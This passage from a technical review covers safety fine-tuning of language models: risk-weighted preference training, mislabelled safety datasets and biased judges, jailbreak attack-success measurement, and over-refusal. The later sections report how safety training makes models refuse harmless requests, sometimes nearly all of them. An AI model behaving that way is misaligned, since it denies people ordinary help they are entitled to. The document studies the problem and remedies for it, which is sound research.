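| Version | Pairs | Example weights |
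|---|---|---|
| Equal | The 10,000 pairs | 1 for every pair |
| Risk-weighted | The same pairs | Risk score divided by the average |
| Shuffled | The same pairs | The same weights, assigned at random |
| Shuffled within categories | The same pairs | The same weights, exchanged only within each harm category |
| More data | The same pairs plus new ones | 1 for every pair |

The shuffled version is needed because unequal weights affect training even when they have nothing to do with risk. Suppose 1,000 pairs have a weight of 5.5 and the other 9,000 have a weight of 0.5. The average is 1, but the overall gradient is about as noisy as an equally weighted one from

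$$\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx3{,}100$$

pairs, assuming the pairs have similar gradients. The shuffled version has the same noise, so any consistent advantage of the risk-weighted version over it must come from which pairs have the large weights. If risk weighting beat the shuffled version but not equal weights, the scores would contain useful information but not enough to make up for the noise.

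Shuffling the risk scores within each harm category would test whether individual scores are worth computing. If that version did as well as full risk weighting, a developer could give each category its own weight instead. The version with more data would use the computing time needed for the risk scores to find extra pairs. It would need the same number of training steps as the others, so that any gain came only from more varied pairs.

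Each version would need more than one training run, because attack success can vary between seeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a standard deviation of 5.4 points between seeds on WildJailbreak. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take nearly 20 runs per version. Results should vary less when training on fixed pairs than when training against a changing attacker, but a few pilot runs would have to confirm this. Testing several checkpoints from each run would also show whether the effect of the weights fades as training continues, as it did in Byrd and Lipton's classifiers.

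The developer would then attack every finished model with a new search, using the same budget each time, and test it on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The developer could draw the wrong conclusion from attack success alone, because it counts a mocking birthday card and a toxic gas recipe equally. Suppose 90% of the test prompts concern minor harms and 10% concern severe ones, and the equally weighted model fails on 4% of both. If the risk-weighted model fails on 6% of the minor prompts and 1% of the severe ones, its overall attack success rate is 5.5%, compared with 4% for the equally weighted model. But if a severe failure does 100 times as much damage as a minor one, the risk-weighted model's expected damage is almost two-thirds lower.

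## Audits of the labels and judges behind the weights

A trial on identical pairs could isolate the effect of risk weighting, but its result would still depend on the labels. An example may look risky because the target model fails on it or because its label is wrong, and a large weight strengthens the training signal in both cases.

### How weighting magnifies label errors

Suppose 5% of the pairs have their chosen and rejected answers the wrong way round, and each of these pairs carries four times the weight of a correct one. Their share of the total weight is

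$$\frac{0.05\times4}{0.05\times4+0.95\times1}\approx17\%$$

DPO pushes harder on pairs where the model's ranking disagrees with the label, which worsens the imbalance during training. Once the model ranks the answers correctly with a scaled margin of 2, a correctly labelled pair gets a push of 0.12 and a reversed pair gets 0.88. The reversed pairs then supply 28% of the total push if all weights are equal, and 61% if they carry the fourfold weight.

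Methods that derive weights from the loss give such pairs more weight. In this example, the reversed pairs have the highest losses, so CVaR over the worst 5% would train only on them.

A judge's errors can make the scores from an adversarial search wrong. Suppose the target model answers the question about cleaning products with a warning that names the products to keep apart, and the judge labels the warning harmful because it names them. The prompt gets a high harmful rate, and the warning becomes the rejected answer in the preference pair. Sampling more answers reduces sampling error, but the judge will make the same mistake on each similar warning.

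When harmful answers are rarer, a larger share of the answers a judge flags are safe. If 2% of answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the safe ones, then 35% of the flagged answers are safe. If 20% of answers are harmful, only 4% of the answers the same judge flags are safe.

### The PiKacHHU audit

Before running the Staged-Competence experiments, Kumar and colleagues checked 92,840 preference pairs from public datasets, about half from PKU-SafeRLHF and the rest from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. GPT-4o-mini classified every answer as safe or unsafe. It labeled 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF safe. Kumar and colleagues kept only the 10,931 pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, and named the resulting dataset PiKacHHU.

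One paper describes the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted. But its totals let us calculate how often each combination occurred, and few pairs are inverted.

| Judge's verdicts | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

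Nearly all the discarded pairs are ties on safety. Training on a reversed pair teaches the model to prefer the unsafe answer. Training on a tie between two unsafe answers teaches it to prefer the less harmful one. That preference may be correct, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse.

The datasets' creators did not intend "chosen" to mean "safe". Ji and colleagues recorded separately which answer in PKU-SafeRLHF was more helpful and which was less harmful, and gave each answer its own safety label. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) explains that HH-RLHF mixes two tasks. In one part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two, without a definition of harm. Kumar and colleagues used the single-turn conversations and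 do not report how many came from each part. If most were ordinary requests for help, one would expect to find safe answers among the rejected ones.

Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness part of the data that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful option, and found 43.7% of them harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to perform, for instance by writing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem with the request in just 11.8%.

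GPT-4o-mini rated 6.6% of the chosen answers in HH-RLHF unsafe, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If 27% of the single-turn pairs came from the harmlessness part, and 43.7% of those had a harmful chosen answer, about 12% of all single-turn pairs would have one. Longer conversations may contain more harm, and the judge may have missed some harmful answers. The hand labels are uncertain too, because only one of the study's authors read each conversation.

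Models can also learn the wrong behaviour from failed answers. After DPO on the whole dataset, GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part alone. Chehbouni and colleagues noticed more replies in which the models apologised for not understanding the question. If the chosen answer to a dangerous prompt was confused in this way, a high risk weight would reinforce the confusion.

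The same audit also gives a reason to weight examples by risk. Chehbouni and colleagues object that HH-RLHF has no severity labels, so a harmless question about alphabet soup counts as much as one about a violent crime.

### How much depends on the judge's policy

The 82.2% figure depends on the judge's threshold for labeling an answer unsafe. GPT-4o-mini labeled about 90% of the PKU-SafeRLHF answers unsafe, averaged over chosen and rejected answers, while the safety labels from Ji and colleagues split the full dataset 54% to 46%. Part of this gap may come from the sample, since Kumar and colleagues used 43,452 of the 166,800 comparisons.

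The threshold for calling an answer unsafe within each area of harm probably matters more than the number of areas. The judge's policy names only four (dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment), while Ji and colleagues use 19 categories, so a longer list of harms is an unlikely explanation. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a user wants to hide a licence plate and take fuel without paying, and the chosen answer gives muddled advice about putting the plate in the trunk. This answer is unsafe under a policy that prohibits any cooperation with a crime, but might not be under one that prohibits only useful help. Running judges with both policies over the same pairs would show how much the figure changes.

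Even a much lower figure would matter for studies that train on the raw pairs. Suppose the rejected answer in a pair describes a severe harm and the chosen answer describes a moderate one. A developer who weights pairs by the severity of the rejected answer might give this pair a weight of 8. Training then favours the moderately harmful answer eight times as strongly as it would with equal weights, although the developer wanted a refusal.

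Unsafe chosen answers affect some of the studies described so far more than others. SafeDPO discards pairs in which both answers are unsafe. The preference games of Horwitz and colleagues depend less on the original choices because they use newly generated answers and a judge's current verdicts. Studies that use the raw choices can still fairly compare weighted and unweighted training on the same pairs, but their results may not hold for pairs with safe chosen answers.

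One comparison suggests that the quality of pairs can matter more than their number. Kumar and colleagues also trained on 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, an older dataset from the same group as PKU-SafeRLHF. After standard DPO on these pairs, LLaMA gave harmful answers 72.2% of the time, compared with 22.2% after training on PiKacHHU, which is a quarter of the size. The models trained on the larger set also ranked only about 63% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with about 89% for PiKacHHU. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier, but the set also covers only 4,617 different prompts, so a lack of variety may have contributed.

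### How often judges agree with people

To validate their judge, Kumar and colleagues had two co-authors label 200 answers without seeing which model wrote them or the judge's verdicts. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the final human labels 93.0% of the time, compared with 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 84.5% for Llama Guard 2 and 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet is the newer and larger of the two Claude models but matched the human labels less often, so a more capable judge does not necessarily follow a given set of annotators more closely. Kumar and colleagues do not report how often the two annotators agreed before they resolved their differences, which would show how much agreement to expect.

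GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly harmful answers labeled safe. The annotators found 13 harmful answers among the 100 it had labeled safe and disagreed with one of its 100 unsafe labels. If those rates held for a model with a measured harmful rate of 10%, the true rate would be about 22%.

Kumar and colleagues argue that their reported improvements are conservative, because standard DPO produces more harmful answers for the judge to miss. This follows if the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from every model. If instead the same share of its "safe" verdicts is wrong for every model, the true gap is about 14% smaller than the measured one. Breaking down the 13 misses by training method would help distinguish these cases, though the counts for each method would be small.

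The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, also selected the training pairs. If it fails to recognise some kind of harmful answer, the filter can keep such answers as chosen answers, training can make them more likely, and the evaluation will not count them as harmful. ARES tackles a similar problem in reinforcement learning by retraining its reward model on cases the model scored wrongly.

Severity is harder to judge than safety. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on their own labels, and it matched the safe or unsafe label 93% of the time. But it found only 64% of the answers labelled severe, and 29% of the answers it classified as severe had a different label. For minor harm, the figures were 47% and 48%. If safe, minor, moderate and severe answers have weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, mistaking a moderate harm for a severe one doubles the pair's weight, and mistaking a safe answer for a severe harm multiplies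 it by eight.

### Lowering the weight of doubtful pairs

Some methods respond to doubtful labels by doing the opposite of risk weighting. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability $q_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability that its label reports the true preference. If $u_i$ is the scaled margin in favour of the labelled choice, the probability of seeing that label is

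$$\frac12+\Bigl(q_i-\frac12\Bigr)\tanh\frac{u_i}{2}$$

Setting a preference pair's reliability to 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 removes the pair's influence, and 0 reverses its label. The method first trains with DPO, then divides each pair's margin by a measure of the margins' overall spread. It lowers the reliability of pairs whose margins strongly contradict their labels and trains again. A penalty keeps the reliability of every other pair at exactly 1.

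With the settings Luo and colleagues used for a language model, a pair keeps full reliability unless its standardised margin is below −0.85. In the first round, a margin of −2 gives a reliability of 0.66. If the spread is 1, this cuts the push on the pair from 0.88 to 0.09, because 0.66 is close to the neutral value of 0.5. A risk weight of 4 would instead raise the push from 0.88 to 3.52.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what one label can reveal. Suppose the true margin $u$ between two answers is known, and the label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. Even the best test for a reversal is wrong with probability

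$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|u|}}$$

This is 27% for a margin of 1 and 5% for a margin of 3. Finding every reversed label among 10,000 pairs would require margins of around $\log 10{,}000\approx9.2$, at which people would prefer the same answer 99.99% of the time. Reversals should therefore be easiest to find where one answer is a clear refusal and the other a dangerous recipe, and hardest where both answers are similarly harmful.

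The language-model experiment used 19,852 helpfulness comparisons, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels reversed at random. The table gives each model's win rate against a model trained with DPO on the original labels, so 50% means the two are equally good. PLC-DPO is another recent correction method.

| Labels reversed | DPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
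| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Reliability weighting prevented the decline, but probably not by finding most of the reversed labels. It caught 30% to 31% of them, and at most half of the pairs it flagged were reversed. PLC-DPO did equally well, although its corrections fell on reversed pairs no more often than they would by chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed. Some of the benefit may therefore come from softening the loss in general, or from limiting the effect of errors already in the original data.

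Random reversals are also an easy case. If a judge consistently mislabels one kind of answer, DPO can learn the mistake. The wrong labels then agree with the model and are still treated as fully reliable. Luo and colleagues note that errors tied to particular features can prevent the first round of DPO from pointing in roughly the right direction, which their guarantees require.

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, use the size of a score gap as a sign of certainty. In their method, self-priority alignment, the model writes several answers, scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness, and writes an improved version. Harmlessness takes priority when the method forms pairs. If $\Delta_i$ is the gap in total score between the two answers and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap in the batch, the example weight is

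$$w_i=\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\bar\Delta}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1$, a gap of twice the average gives a weight of 2, and a gap of half the average gives 0.5. Because the method adds the harmlessness and helpfulness scores, it can give a weight of 0 to a pair that includes a dangerous answer. Suppose a refusal scores 9 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, and a dangerous answer scores 3 and 9. The method ranks the refusal higher, but both totals are 12, so the gap is 0. This can happen when both answers come from the original samples.

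Huang and colleagues compared the weighted loss with an unweighted version and found that harmlessness scores changed by at most 0.08 points across two models and two safety datasets. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, down-weighting unreliable answers raised harmlessness by 0.03 to 0.04 points, while filtering them out raised it by 0.13 to 0.16, though all of these differences are small. The filters keep a prompt only if the improved answer beats every sample on both scores and the scores do not vary too much.

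### Corrupted feedback under CVaR

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study what happens when an adversary reverses labels and the learner cares about the worst outcomes. In each of $K$ rounds, the learner acts and receives one comparison with a fixed reference, and the adversary can reverse up to $C$ labels in total. They bound the learner's total shortfall compared with the best policy. Apart from smaller terms and logarithms, the bound is

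$$\frac d\kappa\sqrt{\frac K\alpha}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the CVaR level, $d$ is the number of features in the reward, and $\kappa$ reflects how strongly preferences respond to differences in reward. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy labels, and the second is the cost of the reversed ones. Compared with the ordinary average, training for the worst 5% of outcomes multiplies the first term by about 4.5 and the second by 20. CVaR can give a single outcome $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight, so an error about that outcome can grow by the same factor. The result is an upper limit, so actual damage may be smaller.

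Their remedy gives a comparison less weight if earlier comparisons provide little information about its features, and it sets this weight before the label arrives. In simulations with 6,000 rounds, 20 reversed labels and $\alpha=0.2$, this roughly halved the shortfall, from about 5,400 to 2,650. The simulations used a task with only nine options and a two-feature reward, and did not include a language model. A version that ignored corruption sometimes had a smaller shortfall, but its confidence limits no longer contained the true reward once the adversary had reversed enough labels.

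### Combining risk and reliability

A developer could multiply a risk weight by a measure of reliability. If a label is right with probability $q$, the pair pushes the model in the right direction with probability $q$ and in the wrong direction with probability $1-q$. At the start of training, the average useful push is therefore proportional to $2q-1$, which suggests the weight

$$w_i=r_i\,(2q_i-1)$$

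for a pair with risk score $r_i$. If the risk score is 4 but the label is only 60% likely to be right, the weight is 0.8. An ordinary pair with a risk score of 1 and a 95% reliable label gets 0.9.

Using a risk weight together with a reliability score fails if both come from the same evidence. A large negative margin raises a loss-based risk weight but lowers Luo and colleagues' reliability score, so the two adjustments work against each other. Ni and Lai's remedy could also conflict with risk weighting, because it down-weights unfamiliar comparisons and rare dangers tend to be unfamiliar.

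In Luo and colleagues' experiment, 17–42% of flagged pairs were really reversed after one pass through the data, and 24–50% after two. These estimates of reliability are worst early in training, when Byrd and Lipton found that example weights had their strongest effect.

Training in separate stages avoids part of the conflict. Ni and Lai adjust for doubtful labels when they estimate the reward and apply CVaR only when they choose a policy. RLHF can separate these steps in the same way, but DPO uses one loss for both.

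Another option is to correct the judge's bias without down-weighting doubtful pairs. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) train on many judge-labelled pairs and a smaller set with both human and judge labels. On the smaller set, they measure how much the DPO loss changes when the human label replaces the judge's, then add the average change to the main loss. The correction also adjusts for differences in how the two sets of answers were generated. A developer could multiply every term by the same risk weight, and the correction would still work on average if the weight did not depend on the label. Finding enough human labels in the dangerous categories would be difficult, and with too few, a handful of heavily weighted disagreements could dominate the correction. Xia and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, summarisation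 and dialogue, without risk weights.

### Telling a hard example from a mislabelled one

Hard examples and mislabelled ones can both have a high loss or a high harmful rate from a single judge, so neither measure is enough to tell them apart. Retraining with new random seeds may not separate them either, because Gao and colleagues found that the same pairs stayed difficult across seeds, as both hard and mislabelled pairs would.

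Changes in the margin may be more informative. If the developer leaves out a suspect pair and trains on related pairs with trusted labels, the suspect pair's margin should rise if its label is right and fall if its label is wrong. This test needs trusted pairs on the same kind of danger, and nobody appears to have tried it on safety data.

For prompts found by adversarial search, a second judge with a different policy can relabel the answers. If both judges label the same answers harmful, the target model probably fails on that prompt. If their labels differ mainly on one type of answer, such as warnings that name dangerous products, the policy needs review before the prompt gets a high weight.

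Human review is the most direct check, and developers can use the risk weights to decide which pairs to review. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs have a weight of 5.5 and the rest have a weight of 0.5. Reviewing those 1,000 pairs covers 55% of the total weight. Reviewing a random sample of the other pairs in the same way would show whether errors are more common among the heavily weighted ones. Reviewers should see both answers without the label or the weight, and should be able to mark both as unsafe. If they do, the developer can keep the prompt and write a new safe answer.

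## What happens to refusals of harmless requests

Training on dangerous prompts can make a model refuse harmless ones, even when the labels are correct. The measured increase in refusals depends so heavily on which harmless prompts are tested that a method can pass one test and fail another.

### Ordinary prompts, alarming words and look-alikes

Researchers test three broad kinds of harmless prompt, all of which a good model would answer. An ordinary prompt might be "How do I clean an oven?" A short prompt with alarming words, like those in XSTest, might be "How do I kill the mould in my shower?" A look-alike prompt copies the form of an attack, as in "You are Professor Vex, who fears no rulebook. Stay in character and tell your students why nobody should mix these two cleaners."

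Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, used reinforcement learning to train an uncensored version of Llama 3 on harmful prompts and on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Harmless test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation (Koala) | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 0% |
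| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 67.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 98.5% |

The first three tests alone would suggest that the training had almost no side effect. JailbreakBench's harmless prompts follow the format of its harmful ones. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless prompts that strong models tend to refuse.

Results on XSTest can be misleading in the same way. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-7B on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that models often refuse. Refusals fell from 30% to 19% on XSTest but rose from 38% to 42% on OR-Bench-Hard. Averages over five random seeds were nearly the same. The training data included prompts from both collections, so unfamiliarity with one of them doesn't explain the difference.

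XSTest is also too small to measure low rates precisely. With 250 safe prompts, each refusal adds 0.4 percentage points to the measured rate, and a model that refuses none of them could still have a true refusal rate of up to 1.2%.

Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Xue and colleagues search the answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses evasive answers that use other words. Chen and colleagues asked three people to read a fine-tuned Llama 2 model's answers to 200 harmless prompts. They counted 21.5% as refusals and 66.5% as useful, which required scores of at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and correctness. The other 12% were neither, so a refusal rate understates how often people don't get a useful answer.

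### How risk weights can teach a style

An adversarial search tends to return prompts that share a style as well as an intent, because it keeps producing variations on framings that have worked. Suppose 1,000 training prompts use role-play, all of them ask for something dangerous, and every chosen answer is a refusal. Role-play then predicts refusal perfectly in this data, so the model can lower its loss by refusing role-play prompts regardless of what they ask for.

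Adding 1,000 role-play look-alikes with helpful chosen answers removes the shortcut, because refusing role-play is now right only half the time. Example weights can bring it back. If each dangerous prompt has a weight of 4 and each look-alike a weight of 1, refusals make up

$$\frac{4\times1{,}000}{4\times1{,}000+1\times1{,}000}=80\%$$

of the total weight on role-play prompts. Weights proportional to a risk score from an adversarial search would be worse still. A look-alike has a risk score near zero, because no ordinary answer to it does much harm, so the look-alikes would almost vanish from the loss. A developer who uses such weights has to set the weight of harmless prompts separately.

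Chen and colleagues work out how a training step on harmful prompts affects a harmless one. Let $m$ be the log-probability of refusing the harmless prompt minus the log-probability of a helpful answer to it. Write $g_r$ and $g_h$ for the gradients of the loss on the refusal and on the helpful answer, and $\bar g$ for the combined gradient of the harmful prompts. A training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful prompts changes $m$ by about

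$$\eta\,\langle g_r-g_h,\ \bar g\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two gradients point in similar directions. The model therefore moves toward refusing the harmless prompt if $\bar g$ has a larger inner product with $g_r$ than with $g_h$. If a developer multiplies the loss on harmful prompts by 4, a single small step moves the model four times as far.

In three models, 70% to 84% of the harmless prompts met a condition that guarantees this movement. The predicted changes correlated only moderately with the actual ones, at 0.24 to 0.37, so the calculation leaves much of over-refusal unexplained.

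In the same study, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with the harmful examples at full, three-quarters and half weight, and changed nothing else.

| Weight of harmful examples | XSTest refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | OKTest refused | Unsafe answers, JailbreakBench | Unsafe answers, four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 34.0% | 7.7% | 4% | 2.1% |
| 0.75 | 9.8% | 32.4% | 4.0% | 9% | 6.4% |
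| 0.5 | 10.2% | 31.4% | 3.3% | 14% | 12.2% |

Halving the weight on harmful examples lowered refusals by 2.5 points on OR-Bench-Hard and 4.3 on OKTest, another set of harmless prompts, and did not change them on XSTest. It also raised unsafe answers by about 10 points. In this range, more weight on harmful examples prevented many unsafe answers and added a modest number of refusals. That tradeoff could get worse above a weight of 1, where few unsafe answers remain. The experiment changed the weight of every harmful example by the same factor, so it did not test putting more weight on the riskiest ones.

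### Evidence for and against style learning

To find the cues that models pick up, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep everything else. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then wrote three more versions that moved away from the original wording and details.

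Before fine-tuning, the uncensored Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions closest to the harmful training prompts and 2.0% of the most distant ones. After supervised fine-tuning with a weight of 0.2 on harmful examples and 0.8 on harmless ones, it refused 71.4% and 45.4%. The fine-tuned model therefore refused harmless prompts more often when they were closer to the harmful ones. With all the weight on harmful examples, the rates were 100% and 96.4%, but these figures are poor evidence that the model learned cues, since a model trained only to refuse may refuse almost anything. The cues in this experiment were topics, events and phrases such as "Can you help me", rather than the role-play of a typical attack.

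The experiment by Gupta and colleagues on self-mined hard prompts gives a rough test of whether models learn to refuse attack style itself, because WildGuardMix contains both look-alikes and plain harmless prompts. Training the 8B model on the hardest half, without look-alikes in the training mix, raised refusals of look-alikes from 20.2% to 80.4% and refusals of plain prompts from 4.5% to 32.0%. On the 3B model, the rates rose from 21.8% to 94.1% and from 5.1% to 55.1%. Refusals of plain prompts rose between two-fifths and three-quarters as much as refusals of look-alikes, so the models learned a general tendency to refuse as well as a response to style.

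The wording of the training answers may contribute to refusals of harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a safety answer into a refusal statement and the reasons for it, and identifies the statement as a significant cause of false refusals. Results for DirectRefusal, a baseline method in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, fit this account. On four reasoning models, it raised XSTest refusals from around 1% or less to between 32% and 50%. On two of them, harmful answers to HarmBench prompts fell by only about 5 points.

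Chen and colleagues separated the effect of repetitive refusals from that of harmful prompts. They measured how much of the training gradients' energy lay in the ten strongest directions. A high share means many examples push the model in the same direction.

| Prompts | Training answers | Share in ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Helpful | 29% |
| Harmless | Refusals | 57% |
| Harmful | The same refusals | 78% |

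Switching to refusals raised the share by 28 points, and switching to harmful prompts raised it by another 21. Both the answers and the prompts therefore make the gradients more similar, which helps refusal spread from one prompt to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured this influence between prompts during safety training and found it particularly high between toxic prompts and harmless ones that look toxic. Over-refusal appeared early in fine-tuning, so stopping training early may not prevent it.

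Studies of models' internal activity suggest that models often have enough information to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones. Chen and colleagues plotted this activity in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes formed separate groups at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more in later layers. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into a few, which may cause some of the overlap.

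*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) draws a similar distinction between registering harm and refusing, for harmful requests in less widely used languages. It subtracts a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones to get a direction that represents harmfulness. A prompt's score along this direction tests whether the model registers harm, and adding or removing the direction tests whether it affects refusal. The paper attributes failures to refuse in these languages to the step from registering harm to refusing. Over-refusal could be the reverse failure, in which a model registers a prompt as harmless and refuses anyway.

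The clearest evidence that style is not the whole explanation comes from an experiment that used no safety training on attacks. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, those that most supported harmful answers. The altered models gave far fewer harmful answers under attack and could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. They also refused more requests, including harmless questions about financial advice, a subject close to ones that models learn to refuse.

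### Adding look-alikes to the training mix

If models learn to refuse a style or a topic, training them on harmless prompts that share it can help. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, adding such prompts reduced refusals substantially but left them well above their starting level.

Xue and colleagues tested how closely the harmless data has to match. They compared 248 harmless training examples built from their rewritten prompts with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, again using supervised fine-tuning of the uncensored Llama 3.

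| Harmless training data | Koala refused | Mathematics refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | Attack success, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| 22,000 general examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

Training on the matched set, which had about a hundredth as many examples as the general set, led to far fewer refusals of harmless prompts, with a small loss of safety. Similarity to the harmful prompts mattered, since refusals on Koala went back up to between 55% and 60% when Xue and colleagues used rewrites that resembled those prompts less. The general set is a weak baseline, though, because a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems after seeing 22,000 harmless examples has probably learned very little from them. The paper also states that refusals after the matched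 training were below their original level, but on this model they were higher on every harmless test.

Chen and colleagues go a step further and alter how the model learns from the difficult harmless prompts. Their method, GOAL, finds the ten strongest directions in the gradients of harmful examples, then deletes the part of each difficult harmless prompt's gradient that lies along them:

$$\tilde g_h=g_h-Pg_h$$

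$P$ projects a gradient onto the ten directions. The method deletes part of the signal for a helpful answer because a refusal and a helpful answer to the same prompt share some of their gradient. For 70% to 76% of the prompts tested, a step along the deleted part would have raised the probability of refusing more than the probability of helping.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this deletion lowered refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 34.0% to 28.1% and raised unsafe answers on JailbreakBench from 4% to 5%. Halving the weight of harmful examples lowered refusals only to 31.4%, with 14% unsafe answers. On OKTest, however, halving the weight led to fewer refusals than the deletion did (3.3% against 6.0%). The full method, which also trains the model to keep harmful and harmless prompts apart in its last layer, lowered refusals on OR-Bench-Hard to 23.0%. GOAL could in principle be used with risk weights, since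 it does not change the gradients of harmful examples, but Chen and colleagues did not combine them.

### Separate rewards and limits on drift

In reinforcement learning, a developer can define success differently for harmless prompts. Beacon, the method in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, does this. If an answer scores $r_s$ for safety, $r_u$ for usefulness and $r_o$ for honesty, its reward on a harmless prompt is

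$$\min\Bigl(r_s,\ \frac{r_s+r_u+r_o}{3}\Bigr)$$

Suppose the model refuses to explain how to kill mould, and the refusal scores 1 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty. A reward based on safety alone would be 1, but this reward is 0.6. A useful answer with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.9 would receive 0.93. Taking the minimum also prevents a high usefulness score from making up for a low safety score.

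The table shows XSTest refusals for Qwen3-8B with and without these separate rewards and Beacon's penalty for drift on harmless prompts.

| Separate rewards | Drift penalty on harmless prompts | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14.4% |
| No | Yes | 7.8% |
| Yes | No | 6.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.2% |

Each part roughly halved refusals, and together the parts removed most of them. Another model refused 25.6% of the safe prompts after ordinary reinforcement learning, but 0.4% with Beacon. XSTest is the only measure of over-refusal, and 1.2% is three prompts, so these results would be more convincing with a harder test. The safety figures in the same ablation are also inconsistent, because a refusal rate of 14.4% would by itself add 3.6 points to an average over the four safety tests, yet the reported average is 2.36%.

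With DPO on fixed pairs, a developer could add a similar drift penalty to the loss on harmless prompts.

### Training on answers that help safely

The remedies described so far still train the model to refuse harmful prompts. Another approach is to train it to give whatever help is safe instead. For the wifi request, this could be the flatmate suggestion and the phone hotspot, without a lecture. If the model then treats a harmless prompt as suspicious, the person still gets something useful.

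In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) have the model write such answers itself. The model first rewrites a sensitive prompt to bring out a plausible legitimate need, following guidelines based on John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies restriction. It then revises its original answer to meet that need, and is fine-tuned on the revisions that a judge finds more helpful.

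Before any fine-tuning, the judge preferred Qwen3.5-27B's revised answers on 70% of the prompts in a safety benchmark and its original answers on 4%. For Mistral-7B, it preferred the originals by 55% to 23%, apparently because the model made little use of the rewritten prompts. The judge rated the two versions equally harmful on more than 90% of prompts for every model. Manoranjan and colleagues report that fine-tuning also made most of the model families more helpful without a loss of safety. But the judge agreed with the majority of human raters on only about three-quarters of the helpfulness comparisons they checked. A model should not simply comply with most of the prompts, so the gains are evidence of better refusals rather than fewer refusals of harmless requests.

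### Safe-completion training at OpenAI

The largest test of this approach used OpenAI's released models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, had learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. In one example, o3 gave full details of a firing circuit for pyrotechnics when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information. Judging requests by their style can therefore let dangerous ones through as well as block harmless ones.

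Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1:

$$r=h\,s$$

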